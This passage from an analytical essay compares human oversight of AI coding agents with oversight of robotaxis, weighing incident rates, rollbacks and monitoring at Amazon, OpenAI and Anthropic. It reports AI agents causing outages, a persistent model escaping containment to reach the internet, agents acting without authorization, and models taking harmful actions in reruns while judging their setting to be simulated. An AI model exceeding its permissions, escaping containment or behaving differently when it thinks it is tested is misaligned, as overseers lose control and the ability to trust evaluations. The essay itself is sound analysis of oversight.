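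- It paused higher-risk training environments, the artificial settings in which a model learns by trial and reward, for several weeks. Most had resumed by August 31, but some remained closed until staff could review them or a better monitor was ready.

Amazon is the closest example of a company restoring human sign-off after a coding agent caused an outage, though it disputes that description. In December 2025, a cost-tracking tool failed in one region of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. The Financial Times later reported that an AI agent caused the failure. Amazon attributed it to a role with misconfigured access, which it said could have caused the same problem with any tool, but it also introduced "mandatory peer review for production access" (access to live systems). The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers agents.

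flyingpenguin's *AWS in Panic Mode to Coverup AI Caused Outage*, a post on a security blog, makes the usual argument from a reversal. A company doesn't add mandatory review over nothing, the blogger reasons, so the earlier guardrails had failed. The access controls evidently did fail, but that doesn't show that the agent was unfit for the work. Amazon's separation of access from autonomy isn't convincing either. If an agent works with an engineer's permissions, as the Financial Times reported, then the breadth of those permissions largely determines its autonomy.

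In March 2026 a similar dispute followed outages on Amazon's shopping site. Fortune (2026) described an email in which a senior vice president reportedly planned to require more senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon called reports of new approval requirements false, and said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. Fortune also relayed a Financial Times report that a meeting document had listed AI-assisted changes as a factor until someone deleted the reference. Amazon has confirmed one new review rule, whose scope is unclear, and denied another.

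### Where cars and agents differ

Robotaxi companies can agree on counting miles, but developers of AI agents count actions, turns, sessions or transcripts, and the choice can greatly change an incident rate. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents, or one per 47,000. In September it reported that a wider search, of about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, had confirmed four, or one per 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mainly because the wider search included much work where such an incident was unlikely. The incident count is also uncertain, because the four incidents comprised seven separate runs.

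OpenAI's monitoring figures have the same weakness. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that tens of millions of coding sessions over five months produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts and none at the highest level. OpenAI defined both what counted as a session and the severity levels, so nobody can compare the result with another company's.

AI agents also lack a settled human benchmark. Police reports and insurance claims show roughly how often people crash, but no public record shows how often engineers delete the wrong data. Amazon told The Register that it had seen no compelling evidence that incidents were more common with AI tools, but it released no data for an independent check, according to Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*. Anthropic's comparison with paid testers is a start, but a tired person clicking "approve" is a low standard, as the average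 driver is for robotaxis.

Past experience with an agent also goes out of date quickly. Waymo updates its software too, but AI developers replace whole models every few months, and a new model can behave differently under the same permissions. OpenAI's limits had seemed adequate partly because earlier models stopped when they reached a limit. The same limits were too weak for the persistent model. Removing supervision could therefore have been sound for the old model but premature for the new one.

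A company also cannot map an agent's work as it maps a city. The user decides what the agent does, and may give it a harder task tomorrow with the same permissions. In Anthropic's study, a person was involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but 67 percent on the most complex. Many users also choose how closely to supervise the agent. By Anthropic's count, 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips the permission prompts. In those cases, a reviewer has no single company decision to judge.

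People usually notice the damage from a car crash, but harm by an AI agent may not come to light for months. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, and the company found it only in August, after its first search had missed it. The Straits Times reported that by late October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

An uneventful record is therefore weaker evidence for an agent than for a car. In the earlier calculation, the absence of a reversal lowered the chance that the removal was premature from 30 to 17 percent. If companies overlook half the events that would have caused a reversal, the absence of one lowers the chance only to 24 percent. A reversal still raises it to 63 percent.

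Models may also behave differently in tests than in real use, which is hardly a concern with driving software. When Anthropic recreated the most serious of its incidents in a simulation, the model involved took severely harmful actions about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so the test may overstate the danger if they were treating the harm as pretend. But in the real incident, the model had also written in its reasoning that the internet was a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was real. In reruns, strengthening that evidence did not meaningfully change the model's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. We therefore can't dismiss the 30 percent as a product of the test. A test could also understate the danger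 if a different model recognized it and behaved better than it would elsewhere.

One advantage of reviewing AI agents rather than cars is that their recorded work can be restarted from a chosen point and repeated, as Anthropic did. One of its models had stopped an attack on its own, but it continued in most of the reruns, so the original stop was less reassuring than it had seemed. Investigators of a single car crash can try something similar in simulation, but they have to model the street and everyone on it. Replays of agents are imperfect too, and OpenAI noted that its own could not reproduce the original settings exactly and that the model might act differently each time.

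### Which lessons carry over

Granting autonomy narrowly makes as much sense for agents as for cars. OpenAI found its long-running model's failures while only some employees had access, when the model could do much less harm than in a public release. For an agent, a narrow grant should specify the model, the kind of task and the permissions, and should end when the model changes. Safely editing a copy of the code is poor evidence that an agent can safely change a live system, much as Waymo learned little about closed freeway lanes from city driving.

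Criteria for restoring human supervision can also be set in advance for AI agents, where they are easier to enforce. Claude Code returns to manual approval after its check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The switch is automatic, so nobody has to decide whether it would look like an admission of failure. By contrast, OpenAI said in September that it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, a condition that outsiders cannot measure.

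But such criteria protect only the work they cover. In April 2026 Anthropic moved staff from their usual work to security and set strict conditions for each team's return, which most teams had met by early summer. Separately, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and let flagged environments back only after they were repaired. Anthropic acknowledges that in its monitoring work it overlooked tests, especially those run by outside partners, where the incidents happened. It also found that reviewers had dismissed some warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms.

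A failure after a fix should raise more suspicion with an AI agent than it did when Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again. An agent that keeps trying may find another gap, whereas a construction zone doesn't change to get around a repair. OpenAI's September incident came after the July halt had focused attention on containment, and the company's own exercise then found more routes to the internet. That exercise and the repairs took no more than 11 days. If OpenAI had not done something comparable before it resumed training after the July halt, resuming was premature on the evidence. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, reported on October 22 that they had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had repaired those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

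The miles-based argument does not carry over to AI agents, because nobody knows what the equivalent of 275 million miles would be. RAND's case for an early start is also weaker for most agents, because it depends on the lives that safer cars would save, while supervising a coding agent for longer mainly reduces output. Anthropic reports that business users of the automated check submit about 25 percent more code changes, though the most productive teams may have adopted it first.

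Pausing an agent is also usually safer than stopping a self-driving car. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, a former NHTSA safety adviser wrote that a language model may give you nonsense while a self-driving car can kill you. Agents that can act on live systems have narrowed that difference, but a paused agent still rarely endangers anyone, while a car stopped on a freeway does. Companies therefore have less excuse for leaving an agent running while they investigate.

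### Working oversight or premature autonomy

OpenAI presents its pause of the long-running model as a sign that its oversight worked. It argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything, so a company should release a model to a few people, watch closely and pull it back when necessary. On this view, a company that never rolls anything back has either been very lucky or isn't watching closely enough. Condon reported that OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again.

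Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, drew the opposite conclusion about Anthropic. Casar (2026) wrote to the company that its earliest known incident, then dated to April, had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic began checking its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and Casar saw no sign that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The word "ever" is speculative, since Anthropic did review samples of test transcripts. But an incident from January, which came to light later, supports his main point because it had gone undetected for even longer.

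We can choose between these views partly by asking who found the problem, how soon, and whether the harm stayed within the limits. OpenAI's internal release does fairly well on these questions. The company noticed the failures itself, its earlier tests had not shown them, and few people had access. The limits did not fully hold, since outsiders were already using the published results by the time OpenAI withdrew them. Still, a small, monitored release was a reasonable way to find out what the tests had missed, so the original decision to grant access looks sound.

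Anthropic's case does worse on all three questions. Another company's disclosure prompted the search, months had passed by then, and the harm reached outsiders. The four-premise argument mostly holds here, because the environment was open from the start and a check of its isolation would have revealed this. But nobody had decided to give the models internet access, so this wasn't a premature removal in the usual sense. Anthropic did decide to run capable models without their cyber safeguards while relying largely on a single layer of protection. On the evidence, that decision was premature even if Anthropic didn't foresee how the models would behave.

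The evidence on Amazon doesn't settle whether it gave its AI agent too much freedom too early. A senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable", The Stack reported. If the employee is right, the answer is yes, but the employee said this after the outages, and outages look more foreseeable in hindsight. A warning written by someone at Amazon before December would be much better evidence.
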